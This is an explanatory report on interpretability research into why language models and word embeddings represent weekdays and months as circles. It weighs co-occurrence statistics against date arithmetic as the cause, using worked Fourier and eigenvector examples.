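# Circular features in language models: separating the symmetry of the data from the symmetry of the task

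## What does it mean that months form a circle in a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It first looks up a fixed vector for the token, called its embedding, and then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and one position in the text an activation or hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each hidden state has 2,304 entries.

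Vectors with 2,304 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers usually start with principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and researchers plot the vectors along two or three of those. The other common tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the vectors. A probe for weekdays might be trained to map each activation to the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), where a is the number of the day, counting Monday as 0.

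"Months form a circle" means that when the model's vectors for the twelve month names are centered on their average and plotted in two suitably chosen dimensions, they lie around a ring in calendar order, with December next to January. A single direction could rank the months from first to twelfth, but it would put December and January at opposite ends, so a second dimension is needed to make them neighbors.

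### The circles of 2024

Discussions of this subject usually start with *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Much interpretability research at the time assumed that a model stores each concept, or "feature", along one direction, so that an activation is a sum of a few such directions. The paper examines whether some features need more than one dimension. This requires a careful definition, because any two unrelated directions span a plane, so a plane alone isn't evidence of a two-dimensional feature.

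The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. If the parts are independent, the feature is separable, as in the paper's example of latitude and longitude. If they are never active together, it is a mixture, such as a code that gives each breed of dog its own axis. A circle is irreducible. However the axes are turned, the horizontal coordinate constrains the vertical one, so the circle is not separable, and no narrow straight band through the plane holds most of the points, so it is not a mixture.

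Real activations never satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across 1,000 rotation angles. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index, which, despite the name, means that the coordinates are hard to separate.

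To find candidates, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are small secondary networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Two entries would be enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at nearly every point, which the training penalty on active entries discourages. Spreading many entries around the circle and using a few at a time incurs a smaller penalty. Neighbouring entries then point in similar directions, so clustering the dictionary by angle should gather all the entries of one circle into one cluster. The researchers rebuilt the hidden states from one cluster at a time and inspected PCA plots of the results.

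In GPT-2 small, they sorted roughly 25,000 dictionary entries from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 by eye. Three of these clusters showed weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, each in order around a ring. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, the 65,536 dictionary entries for layer 8 gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found circles of weekdays and months. In the Mistral circles, tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

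The scores supported the visual inspection, though unevenly. The GPT-2 clusters for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 by a product of the two scores. A second way of combining the scores ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th, so an automatic search for irreducible features would not necessarily have put the months near the top. The ring usually appears in the second and third principal components, because the first tracks how strongly the feature is active, and the whole figure is closer to a cone than a circle.

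The positions between the points on the circle may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, which would mean that positions between two days represent times between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and doubt it. Clock times did shift the weekday vectors in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty arcs between them. It seems safest to think of the weekdays as seven points arranged in a ring. An explanation of the ring's origin still has to account for the cyclic order of those points.

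Another result bears on where the circles come from. In 2024, Engels and colleagues gave the models date problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and intervening on its circles changed its answers. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, about what random guessing among the valid answers would average (7 and 12). So GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, at least in this form.

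### Two symmetries of the week

Weekdays are cyclic in two senses that everyday language doesn't distinguish. We can number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and count modulo 7, so that 0 follows 6.

The first sense concerns which words keep company in text. Let P(i) be the frequency of day i in a corpus, and P(i, j) the frequency with which days i and j appear within a few words of each other. Common words appear near everything, so Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, compare the joint frequency with what the separate frequencies predict:

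M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

The value is zero when two words meet exactly as often as independence would predict, positive when they meet more often, and always between −2 and 2. These numbers are the co-occurrence statistics of the week. They have *data symmetry* if they depend only on the cyclic distance between the days:

M(i, j) = C(j − i mod 7)

for some function C. Put differently, moving every day forward by s leaves the table unchanged: M(i + s, j + s) = M(i, j). Monday and Tuesday then attract each other exactly as strongly as Thursday and Friday do, or Sunday and Monday. Since the order within a pair makes no difference to M, the 21 pairs of distinct weekdays share just three values, one for neighbours, one for days two apart and one for days three apart. Mathematicians call a table of this kind a circulant matrix.

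No corpus satisfies this perfectly. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for months in a 17-million-word extract of Wikipedia. They replaced each pair's value with the average for all pairs the same distance apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the table (R² = 0.87). That is a good approximation for natural text. Days of the week may well fit less closely, because people often mention Saturday and Sunday together.

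The second sense concerns questions and their answers. "What day is b days after day a?" has the answer

f(a, b) = a + b mod 7

which is modular addition, or addition that wraps around. It has *task symmetry*: if the starting day moves by s, the answer moves by s as well.

f(a + s, b) = f(a, b) + s mod 7

Two days after Monday is Wednesday. Start three days later, on Thursday, and the answer is three days later too, Saturday.

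The two formulas look alike and are easy to confuse. Data symmetry means that a number stays the same when the words shift, while task symmetry means that the answer shifts with them. Data symmetry is a property of a corpus and holds to varying degrees, whereas task symmetry follows from how the calendar works and holds exactly, regardless of any text. The two also differ when the week is reversed, so that Monday swaps with Sunday, Tuesday with Saturday, and so on. A perfectly symmetric table M stays the same, because distances are the same in both directions, but the task changes, because "two days after" becomes "two days before". Pair counts of this kind therefore determine the ring but not the direction of time around it.

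### Two explanations of the circle

According to the data explanation, the circles come from co-occurrence and require no arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues give the strongest version of this explanation. They start with word embedding models, which learn only from pair counts. These models are never trained to do month arithmetic, yet their month vectors form a circle, and Karkada and colleagues prove that symmetry in the data is enough to produce one. They then find matching geometry in Gemma 2 2B. To connect the two cases, they cite earlier studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before complicated ones, so any circuits that form later have to build on existing geometry. They conclude that "task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles" largely govern the geometry. They acknowledge that the proof covers only the word embedding models, and the case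 for large language models rests on the resemblance.

Others have reached the same view in different ways. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that in Wikipedia text January appears more often with February and December than with August, and that this pattern makes the leading principal components of the month vectors form a circle. Storan and colleagues extend the mathematics from cycles to other symmetries, including those of musical chords and of positions on the night sky. If one principle explains all these cases, we may not need an explanation specific to date arithmetic.

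The task explanation starts from the fact that a circle makes calendar arithmetic simple. If the weekdays sit at equal angles, adding b days is a rotation by b sevenths of a full turn, and the wrap-around from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule. Small networks trained only on modular addition also develop circular representations, which they can't have inherited from natural text. Engels and colleagues credit that finding to Liu and colleagues (2022), and credit Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues with working out how such networks use the circles. Karkada and colleagues cite Gromov (2023) and related work for the suggestion that circles may let large language models compute modular sums efficiently too. The task explanation concludes that training produces the circle because it improves next-token prediction, since ordinary text is full of schedules, deadlines and anniversaries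 that a model must get right to predict well.

That last step is an inference, and most of the work behind it is about what circles do in networks that already have them. Still, the small networks show that a task can produce a circle without any help from word co-occurrence, which the data explanation cannot account for. GPT-2's failure at date problems is only weak evidence against the task explanation, because a model might have learned enough about dates to shape its vectors without being able to answer an explicit question.

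The two explanations could both be true. Co-occurrence could create the circle early in training, and arithmetic could later sharpen it or put it to use. Karkada and colleagues themselves write that models exploit this kind of structure for addition. Each cause might also have been enough alone, in which case the circle would remain after removing one, and this would prove very little about the other.

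### Why the origin matters

Interpretability researchers would like to infer a model's algorithm from its internal geometry, and the obvious inference from a circle is that the model adds days by rotating. How strongly the circle supports this depends on what produces circles. Suppose a model that adds by rotation always has a circle, and a model that doesn't has one with probability p. Finding a circle then multiplies the odds of rotation by 1/p. If only the task can produce circles, p is close to zero, so finding one nearly proves that the model adds by rotation. But p is close to one if the statistics of ordinary text are enough to produce a circle, and finding one is then almost no evidence about the algorithm.

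The obvious reading fails in at least one case. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) presented the reasoning from small networks to language models as a natural hypothesis and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. This model has the circle of months, and it answers most month problems correctly when the offset is at most a year. But when asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary numbers, gets 14, and then converts 14 into February.

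## Why can ordinary text not reveal where the circle comes from?

Llama-3.1-8B doesn't add months by rotating, but pressure to answer date questions could still have produced its circle early in training, even if the finished model no longer needs it. Studying more models of the same kind won't settle where the circle comes from, because they all learn from text by people who use the same calendar, and that calendar gives both the data and the task their symmetry.

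### One cause with two effects

The calendar influences which things happen close together in time, and people tend to mention such things together. For example, a meeting that can't happen on Monday often moves to Tuesday. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words. "Ski" goes with winter, so it should appear near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" should do the reverse. The calendar also determines which answers to date questions are correct.

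So there are two possible paths from the calendar to the circle:

calendar → which date words co-occur → circle

calendar → which answers are correct → circle

The data explanation is that the circle comes from co-occurrence, and the task explanation is that it comes from the correct answers. The calendar shapes both, which makes it what statisticians call a confounder. The usual way around a confounder is to find cases where one of its effects changes and the other doesn't. Ordinary English text has no such cases for weekdays, because it always uses the same seven-day week, so each day has the same neighbours and sums with days have the same answers.

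By Bayes' rule, finding a circle multiplies the odds of the data explanation against the task explanation by the probability of a circle under the first divided by its probability under the second. Both probabilities are close to one, so the odds barely change. Finding circles in more models doesn't help, because each finding multiplies the odds by about one again. Although the circles in GPT-2, Mistral, Llama and Gemma are good evidence that language models commonly form them, they give us almost no evidence about why.

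With numbers, researchers have been able to try both paths separately. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained models of about 300 million parameters and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from its embedding. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For a model that learned from ordinary web text, the probe scored 85 on the last digit. Some of that text may have contained sums, but the probe still scored 45 when each training sequence held at most one number, which leaves nothing to add. The researchers then trained models on nothing but addition problems, with numbers of up to nine digits, and the probes were close to perfect. (These models handle long numbers in blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and remainders become useful.)

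Either kind of training can produce remainders that a probe can read, so we can't tell from a successful probe which kind a model had. The experiments by Fu and colleagues are the closest precedent for this problem, though they did not use weekdays or months.

### Arithmetic sentences change the pair counts

The two paths are also less separate than they appear in the diagram. Date arithmetic reaches a language model only as text, and a sentence that states a correct sum also puts two day names next to each other. The example below, including its probabilities, was invented for this report.

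Suppose a corpus contains only true sentences of the form "b days after a is c". The starting day a is equally likely to be any day of the week. The offset b is 1 with probability 0.5, 2 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.2. We count how often each pair of day names appears in the same sentence, ignoring order.

Take Monday and Tuesday. They meet only when the sentence starts from Monday and the offset is 1, which happens with probability 1/7 × 0.5 = 1/14. If the two day names in each sentence were independent, the pair would turn up with probability 2 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 2/49. Dividing 1/14 by 2/49 gives 1.75, so Monday and Tuesday meet 1.75 times as often as chance. The result is the same for every pair of neighbours, and the same steps give the other distances:

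| Distance between the two days | Offsets 1, 2, 3 at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Offsets 0 to 6, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0 | 1 |
| 1 day | 1.75 | 1 |
| 2 days | 1.05 | 1 |
| 3 days | 0.70 | 1 |

The values in the middle column have exact data symmetry and, apart from the missing same-day pairs, fall as the distance between days grows, even though the corpus contains only arithmetic. A word embedding model would find a cyclic pattern in this corpus without ever connecting the offset to the answer. Even a model that predicts the last word could do fairly well without the offset, because it would be right half the time if it always named the day after *a*.

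The claim that "the task produced the circle" is ambiguous. It could mean that sentences about date arithmetic supplied the pair counts, which is the mechanism in the data explanation, or that the model needed a circle to work out the answers. Only the second meaning is an alternative to the data explanation, and a corpus with skewed offsets can't be used to distinguish the two.

In the last column, the offsets run from 0 to 6 with equal probability. The sentences are all still true, but every pair of days now appears together exactly as often as it would by chance. So does every pair of an offset and a day, so knowing that a sentence contains "two" doesn't help predict which day it starts or ends on. The rule is now a third-order statistic, meaning a regularity that is visible only in all three words together. Each of the 49 true combinations appears seven times as often as it would if the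 three words were independent, and the other 294 never appear.

The weekday test from Engels and colleagues is balanced in this way. It asks about each of the seven days with every offset from one to seven, where seven is equivalent to zero because it leads back to the same day. A corpus made of those 49 questions and their answers would have no cyclic pattern in its pair counts. Ordinary text is unlikely to be this balanced, because people probably write "two days after" far more often than "six days after".

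Pair counts are also part of what a language model has to predict. After "open from Monday to", for example, a good guess is "Friday". Learning which days occur together lowers the training loss even when the text involves no date arithmetic. Below, "the task" means only date arithmetic, the rule that takes a and b to c.

### Calendar order as a clue

So far both explanations predict a circle, but they may predict different orders of the days around it. The calculations in this part are also original.

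There is more than one way to put seven days on a circle at equal spacing. Keep Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, and place day a at k × a sevenths of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1 the days follow the calendar. At frequency 2 each day is two sevenths of a turn beyond the one before it, so the week goes around the circle twice, and the days from the second lap land between those from the first. Each placement is a Fourier mode, a sine and cosine pattern over the ordered words. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1, which leaves three distinct circles:

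| Frequency | Order around the circle | Weight in the pair counts | Most easily confused days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday | 1.29 | 1 day apart |
| 2 | Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday | −0.77 | 3 days apart |
| 3 | Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday | −0.77 | 2 days apart |

The weights come from the corpus with skewed offsets. Converting its ratios to the co-occurrence measure M gives C(1) = 0.55, C(2) = 0.05 and C(3) = −0.35 for days one, two and three apart. The weight of frequency k is then

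λ(k) = C(0) + 2C(1) cos(2πk/7) + 2C(2) cos(4πk/7) + 2C(3) cos(6πk/7)

In a word embedding model, a mode with a larger weight contributes more to the vectors. Frequency 1 has the largest weight because its wave changes least from one day to the next, giving similar coordinates to the days that co-occur most. It therefore dominates the vectors, and calendar neighbours sit side by side. For seven words, this holds whenever co-occurrence falls with cyclic distance, not just for the numbers chosen here.

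The table sets C(0), the value for a day paired with itself, to zero. In the invented corpus, no day is ever paired with itself, so the true value is −2, and using it would lower all three weights by 2. Karkada and colleagues note that changing the diagonal of such a table shifts every weight equally without changing their order. But a drop of 2 would make all the weights negative, with frequency 1 the smallest in absolute size, and some embedding models rank modes by absolute size. The example therefore works best as one part of ordinary text, where an article about Monday often names Monday twice.

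Addition modulo 7 works equally well on all three circles. At frequency 2, Saturday sits at 10/7 of a turn, which is the same place as 3/7. Adding three days is a rotation by 6/7. The total is 9/7, which is the same place as 2/7, where Tuesday sits. Every other sum works too, because multiplying the numbers by the frequency k and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first. The answer is also equally easy to read from each circle. If a model scores each day by the cosine of its angle from the computed answer, the correct day scores 1 and the best wrong day scores 0.62 at all three frequencies.

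If the task favours no frequency, incidental details of training may determine which one the model learns. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues found something similar in models trained on additions small enough for each number to be a single token. These sums don't wrap around, so the task requires no particular period, and the frequencies in the embeddings varied with the random seed and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights). The parallel with weekday sums is loose, because those do wrap around.

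In real language models, the days are arranged in calendar order. The best evidence comes from a check that doesn't assume this order. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each weekday and, using all the activation dimensions, found the shortest of the 360 possible closed routes through the seven averages. For every ring they fitted in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the shortest route followed calendar order. The circular probes that Engels and colleagues used are weaker evidence because they are trained to map each day to its calendar position, so they fit the frequency-1 component whether or not it is the largest.

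At first sight this favours the data explanation quite strongly. If the task left the frequency to chance, one model would settle on frequency 1 a third of the time, and three independent models would all do so once in 27. The data explanation makes calendar order close to certain, so the odds would move by about 27 to 1. For months the shift per model is smaller. Only frequencies 1 and 5 give all twelve months separate places on a single circle, so chance alone would produce the calendar half the time. (At frequency 5, January's neighbours are June and August.)

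But those odds count only against a task explanation in which real date questions give no advantage to frequency 1. There are at least two reasons to think such questions do favor frequency 1, though both rest on assumptions about ordinary text rather than measurements.

One assumption is that most date questions involve small offsets. With the skewed offsets, a model that ignores the offset and predicts c from a alone does best by giving probability 0.5 to the next day, 0.3 to the day after that and 0.2 to the one after. The Fourier modes of this table of predictions have strengths of 0.77 for frequency 1, 0.33 for frequency 2 and 0.36 for frequency 3, so a network with room for only one circle would gain most from the calendar circle, at frequency 1. When all seven offsets are equally likely, all three strengths are zero and this advantage disappears. Here the arithmetic again leaks into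 the pair counts, so it is debatable whether a circle that formed this way would support the task explanation at all.

The other assumption is that training penalises near misses less than larger errors. The last column of the table of frequencies shows which days each circle makes easiest to confuse. An imprecise model using frequency 1 will mistake Wednesday for Tuesday or Thursday, while one using frequency 2 will mistake it for Saturday or Sunday. The standard training loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it would penalise both mistakes equally if every sentence named the right day. But people miscount, write around midnight, and say "a couple of days" when they mean three. If the text is sometimes off by one, a model should give the neighbouring days some probability, and frequency 1 makes that easy.

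Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that track whether a sum is odd or even. In date arithmetic, probability then moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, so near misses occur when this model's arithmetic loses precision. The experiment doesn't address whether near misses give a lower training loss than larger errors.

If either assumption holds, it holds for every model trained on similar text. The three models are then not independent draws, and the odds fall from 27 to 1 towards even. Calendar order still gives the data explanation some support, because finding Monday next to Friday would have counted strongly against it. But a task explanation that accounts for how people ask about dates also predicts calendar order.

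### What an experiment has to vary

Separating the explanations requires changing the pair counts and the arithmetic rule independently, and the invented corpus allows either to be changed while the other is held fixed. Making all seven offsets equally likely removes the cyclic pair counts but keeps every sentence true, so the task stays the same. If the circle still appears, the pair counts within those sentences can't have produced it.

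The opposite change starts from the skewed corpus and swaps the offset words at random between sentences, which makes some sentences false, such as "three days after Monday is Tuesday". The two day names in each sentence stay where they were, so their ratios are still 1.75, 1.05 and 0.70. The offset words are as common as before and, as before, none is tied to a particular day. The swap therefore removes the three-word rule without changing any pair count. This is a fixed-statistics comparison, so if the circle is weaker after the swap, the rule must have contributed to it.

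In a realistic corpus, controlling the pairs of date words within a sentence isn't enough, because days also co-occur across sentences and other words can carry the same pattern. If "ski" and "snow" both often appear near December and January, the two months will resemble each other even in a corpus where they never appear together.

A more ambitious design is a conflict corpus, in which the pair counts imply one cyclic order of the words and the arithmetic implies another. Two different orders do not always conflict. Suppose the filler text favours the sequence Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, while the sums follow the ordinary calendar. There is no conflict, because that sequence is the circle at frequency 2, and addition works on it too. Of the 360 cyclic orders of seven days, three are compatible with addition by rotation, so the pair counts have to follow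 one of the other 357. The sums also need evenly spread offsets, or they will add calendar-ordered pairs of their own.

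## Can co-occurrence alone produce the circle?

Researchers can use word embedding models to test the data explanation without a special corpus. These models are trained only on counts of how often pairs of words occur together, so the fact that two days after Monday is Wednesday can affect their vectors only through those counts.

Their month vectors form a circle all the same, and Karkada and colleagues derived its shape from the table of co-occurrence statistics.

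### From pair counts to vectors

The best-known word embedding algorithm, word2vec, works through a corpus and adjusts the vectors as it goes, aligning those of words that often occur together and pushing apart those of unrelated words. In an earlier paper (2025), Karkada and other colleagues showed that this comes close to solving a simpler problem. Let W be a matrix with one row per word, holding that word's vector, and let M be the table of co-occurrence statistics. The problem is to choose W so as to minimise

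‖WWᵀ − M‖²

The entries of WWᵀ are the inner products of the word vectors, so each pair of words should have an inner product close to its entry in M. The inner product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way.

The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that the table only rescales: multiplying M by the list gives the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, ordered from the largest eigenvalue down, the best vector for word i in d dimensions is

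w(i) = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

This version can use only positive eigenvalues. In practice, word2vec removes this restriction by keeping two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. The formula then contains √|λ| and ranks the eigenvectors by |λ|.

We need only a small part of this to predict the geometry of the months. If the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M in full, and M has no negative eigenvalues, the inner products among the month vectors equal the twelve-by-twelve block of M for the months. Inner products fix a set of points up to rotation and reflection, so this block determines the shape.

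### Why a symmetric table gives waves

The central assumption of the theory is that the months have data symmetry:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) R(distance between i and j)

Each entry of M is then 2(R − 1)/(R + 1), so the months' block of M is a circulant matrix.

Karkada and colleagues derive this symmetry from their hidden variable, the time of year. Suppose each word i has a favourite time of year t(i), and its frequency at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − t(i))), where g is the same seasonal profile for every word. If words appear independently of one another once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

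P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) (1 + K(t(i) − t(j)))

where K measures how much the two profiles overlap. For example, suppose each month's name is 60% more common than average at its peak, 60% less common half a year later, and follows a cosine in between. Then K is 0.18 times the cosine of the angle between the two months. Neighbouring months co-occur about 16% more often than chance and opposite months 18% less often, although no sentence in this imaginary corpus relates one month to another.

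A circulant table always has waves as its eigenvectors. Moving every word forward by one leaves the table unchanged, and moving a wave forward by one gives a wave of the same frequency. Multiplying a wave by the table can therefore change the wave's size but not its shape. These waves are the Fourier modes of the previous section, and their weights λ(k) are the eigenvalues.

### A week worked through

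Take an illustrative table for the weekdays, with entries of 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Monday's row, from Monday to Sunday, is

1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6

The slowest cosine wave over the same days is

1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.43, which is 1.43 times Monday's value of 1 in the wave. Tuesday's row is the same list shifted by one place, and the same calculation gives 0.89, which is 1.43 times Tuesday's value of 0.62. The other five days also come out multiplied by 1.43, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table with eigenvalue 1.43.

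Repeating this for the other waves gives all seven eigenvalues:

| Wave | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors | Radius of its circle | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.00 | 1 | – | – |
| Frequency 1 | 1.43 | 2 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Frequency 2 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.30 | 16% |
| Frequency 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.27 | 12% |

The constant wave has the largest eigenvalue, but it adds the same number to every day's vector and disappears when researchers center the vectors on their average. The others come in pairs because each frequency has a sine and a cosine, and one is just the other moved along the week. The equal eigenvalues in a pair are what make a circle instead of an oval. With the days numbered from Monday = 0, the centered vector for day a is

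w(a) = √(2/7) × (√λ(1) cos(2πa/7), √λ(1) sin(2πa/7), √λ(2) cos(4πa/7), √λ(2) sin(4πa/7), √λ(3) cos(6πa/7), √λ(3) sin(6πa/7))

The circle at frequency k has radius √(2λ(k)/7), which is 0.64 for frequency 1. For a set of n words, n replaces 7. When n is even, as with months, the highest-frequency wave is not part of a pair, so its factor is √(1/n) instead of √(2/n).

We can check that these vectors reproduce the table. The first circle contributes 0.41 × 0.62 to the inner product of Monday and Tuesday, and the other two subtract 0.09 × 0.22 and 0.07 × 0.90, which leaves 0.17. Adding 3/7 for the constant wave gives the original 0.60.

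So each day sits on three circles. PCA shows the largest circle first, and the days follow calendar order around it. The faster waves are overtones, which bend the ring out of its plane. In three dimensions, Karkada and colleagues' month vectors lie on a saddle, because the third component belongs to the first overtone. The formula also gives seven points with no curve between them, which fits the seven separate clusters that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B.

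Real weeks are less regular than this. Suppose the entry for Saturday and Sunday is 0.8 instead of 0.6. The table is no longer circulant, and the two eigenvalues of 1.43 separate into about 1.53 and 1.42. The ring becomes an oval, but the days spread only about 4% more along its length than across its width, and they stay in order. Data without perfect symmetry can therefore still produce a near-circle.

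### The size of the overtones

For months, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Their formula scales the year to a length of 2, so that the greatest possible distance is 1:

C(x) = Σ exp(−|x + 2m| / σ), summed over all whole numbers m

The sum is there because "January" in an article about April may mean last January, next January or one further away. The number σ sets how slowly the association fades. For a year divided into many equally spaced words, the amplitude of frequency n is

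a(n) = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

The radius on a plot is this amplitude times √(2/number of words). If σ is 1, meaning the association fades by a factor of about 2.7 over half a year, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15.

For every value of σ, the amplitudes shrink as the frequency rises, so the calendar circle is the largest. The first overtone always has at least half the circle's amplitude, so a language model's months should not form a perfectly flat ring. This prediction tests the theory better than "there will be a circle" because it is more specific.

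### The months in Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on English Wikipedia as of November 2023. After dropping short articles and rare words, they had 2.72 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted two words as a pair if at most 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight, and then computed the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M.

In the measured table, the block for the months shows the diagonal stripes of a circulant matrix, and the exponential curve fits it closely except in the entries that pair a month with itself. This mismatch doesn't affect the order of the eigenvalues. The month vectors form a ring in calendar order. When the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates of the year formed a closed loop whose frequencies and amplitudes also matched the theory.

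Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their overall scale. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The inner products of the trained vectors therefore match a version of M with every eigenvalue made positive, and computing that version requires the whole vocabulary, not just the months.

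Storan and colleagues repeated the month test on their much smaller extract of Wikipedia. The four largest eigenvalues fell into two approximate pairs, one for the circle and one for the first overtone. They rotated each predicted circle into line with the measured one and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the predicted and actual positions of a month, where 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the month labels, the similarity was 0.35. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the main circle and 66 degrees on the overtone, compared with 30 and 60 under perfect symmetry.

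"May" fits less neatly because a word embedding has one vector per spelling, so the month shares its vector with the verb in "it may rain", which isn't tied to a season. Karkada and colleagues left the word out when they computed the axes of their plots, and Storan and colleagues separated the two senses before counting.

These results show that pair counts are sufficient for a circle, at least in word embeddings. Arithmetic may still contribute to those counts, since any date sums in Wikipedia add pairs of months to the table. Most pairs probably come from date ranges, seasons and biographies, but the counts don't distinguish between these sources and date sums. The circle also doesn't depend on the months' own pairs. It survives when Karkada and colleagues erase all of those pairs from the table, because other seasonal words preserve the pattern.

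### Circles need compression too

Synthetic data can rule out arithmetic in the corpus as the source of the circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes an experiment with twelve artificial on/off features that represent the months. To generate each example, the researchers picked a point on a circle, added noise to it, and switched on each feature with a probability that was higher for features closer to that point. Neighbouring features therefore often come on together. The data contain no words, offsets or sums.

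They then trained autoencoders on these examples. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer dimensions, and is trained to reconstruct the input from it. Each feature has a direction in the bottleneck, and these directions may or may not form a circle. In one version, the output was a linear function of the bottleneck. In the other, the output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

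When the bottleneck had fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the twelve features by their cyclic correlations, much as the linear network did. So a cyclic pattern of co-occurrence can produce a circle even when the data contains no arithmetic.

But the circle disappeared as the bottleneck widened, even though the symmetry of the data stayed the same. From six to ten dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features as antipodal pairs, in which two features share an axis and point in opposite directions. If January is +1 on an axis and July is −1, the network can read January from the positive side and July from the negative side. When one month is on, the ReLU sets the other's negative output to zero. The arrangement fails when both are on, because they cancel, but months half a year apart are seldom on together in these data. With twelve dimensions, every feature had room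 for its own direction, and the directions were nearly at right angles.

In the theory of word embeddings, by contrast, adding dimensions leaves the circle in place, because the embedding must match the table and similar months therefore need similar vectors however many dimensions there are. An autoencoder only has to recover its input, and similar vectors help with that only when it has too few dimensions. Co-occurrence therefore produces a circle only if the training objective rewards similar vectors for words that occur together, or if there is enough pressure to compress.

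The researchers found the same behaviour with real text. They took blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded only which of 10,000 words occurred in each block. PCA on the raw data columns for the twelve months already gave a circle. A ReLU autoencoder with a bottleneck of 1,000 dimensions reproduced the circle, and autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, gave a similar ring for the weekdays.

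Related words help explain why the network keeps this structure. Given only "Christmas" as input, it output about 0.2 where the correct value was 1. In real blocks, words such as "December" add to that value, and in 81% of the validation blocks containing "Christmas", the other words improved the result. Placing words near those they often appear with lets the network recover many words from few dimensions. As the bottleneck widened, however, the months stopped forming a ring here too.

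A second pressure comes from weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If d features have separate directions of length one, that sum is d. Projecting them onto the m most important directions in the data reduces the sum to m. Weight decay therefore favours this compressed arrangement, and in these experiments it kept related words clustered at widths where the clusters weakened without it.

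Language models are probably on the compressed side. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions. That is about 111 tokens per dimension, compared with 10 words per dimension in the autoencoder that showed the ring of months. The comparison is rough because a language model also has features other than its tokens, and frequent words may take up a disproportionate share of the space.

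### From word embeddings to transformers

The proof does not cover transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. At each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector for a month depends on the words around it.

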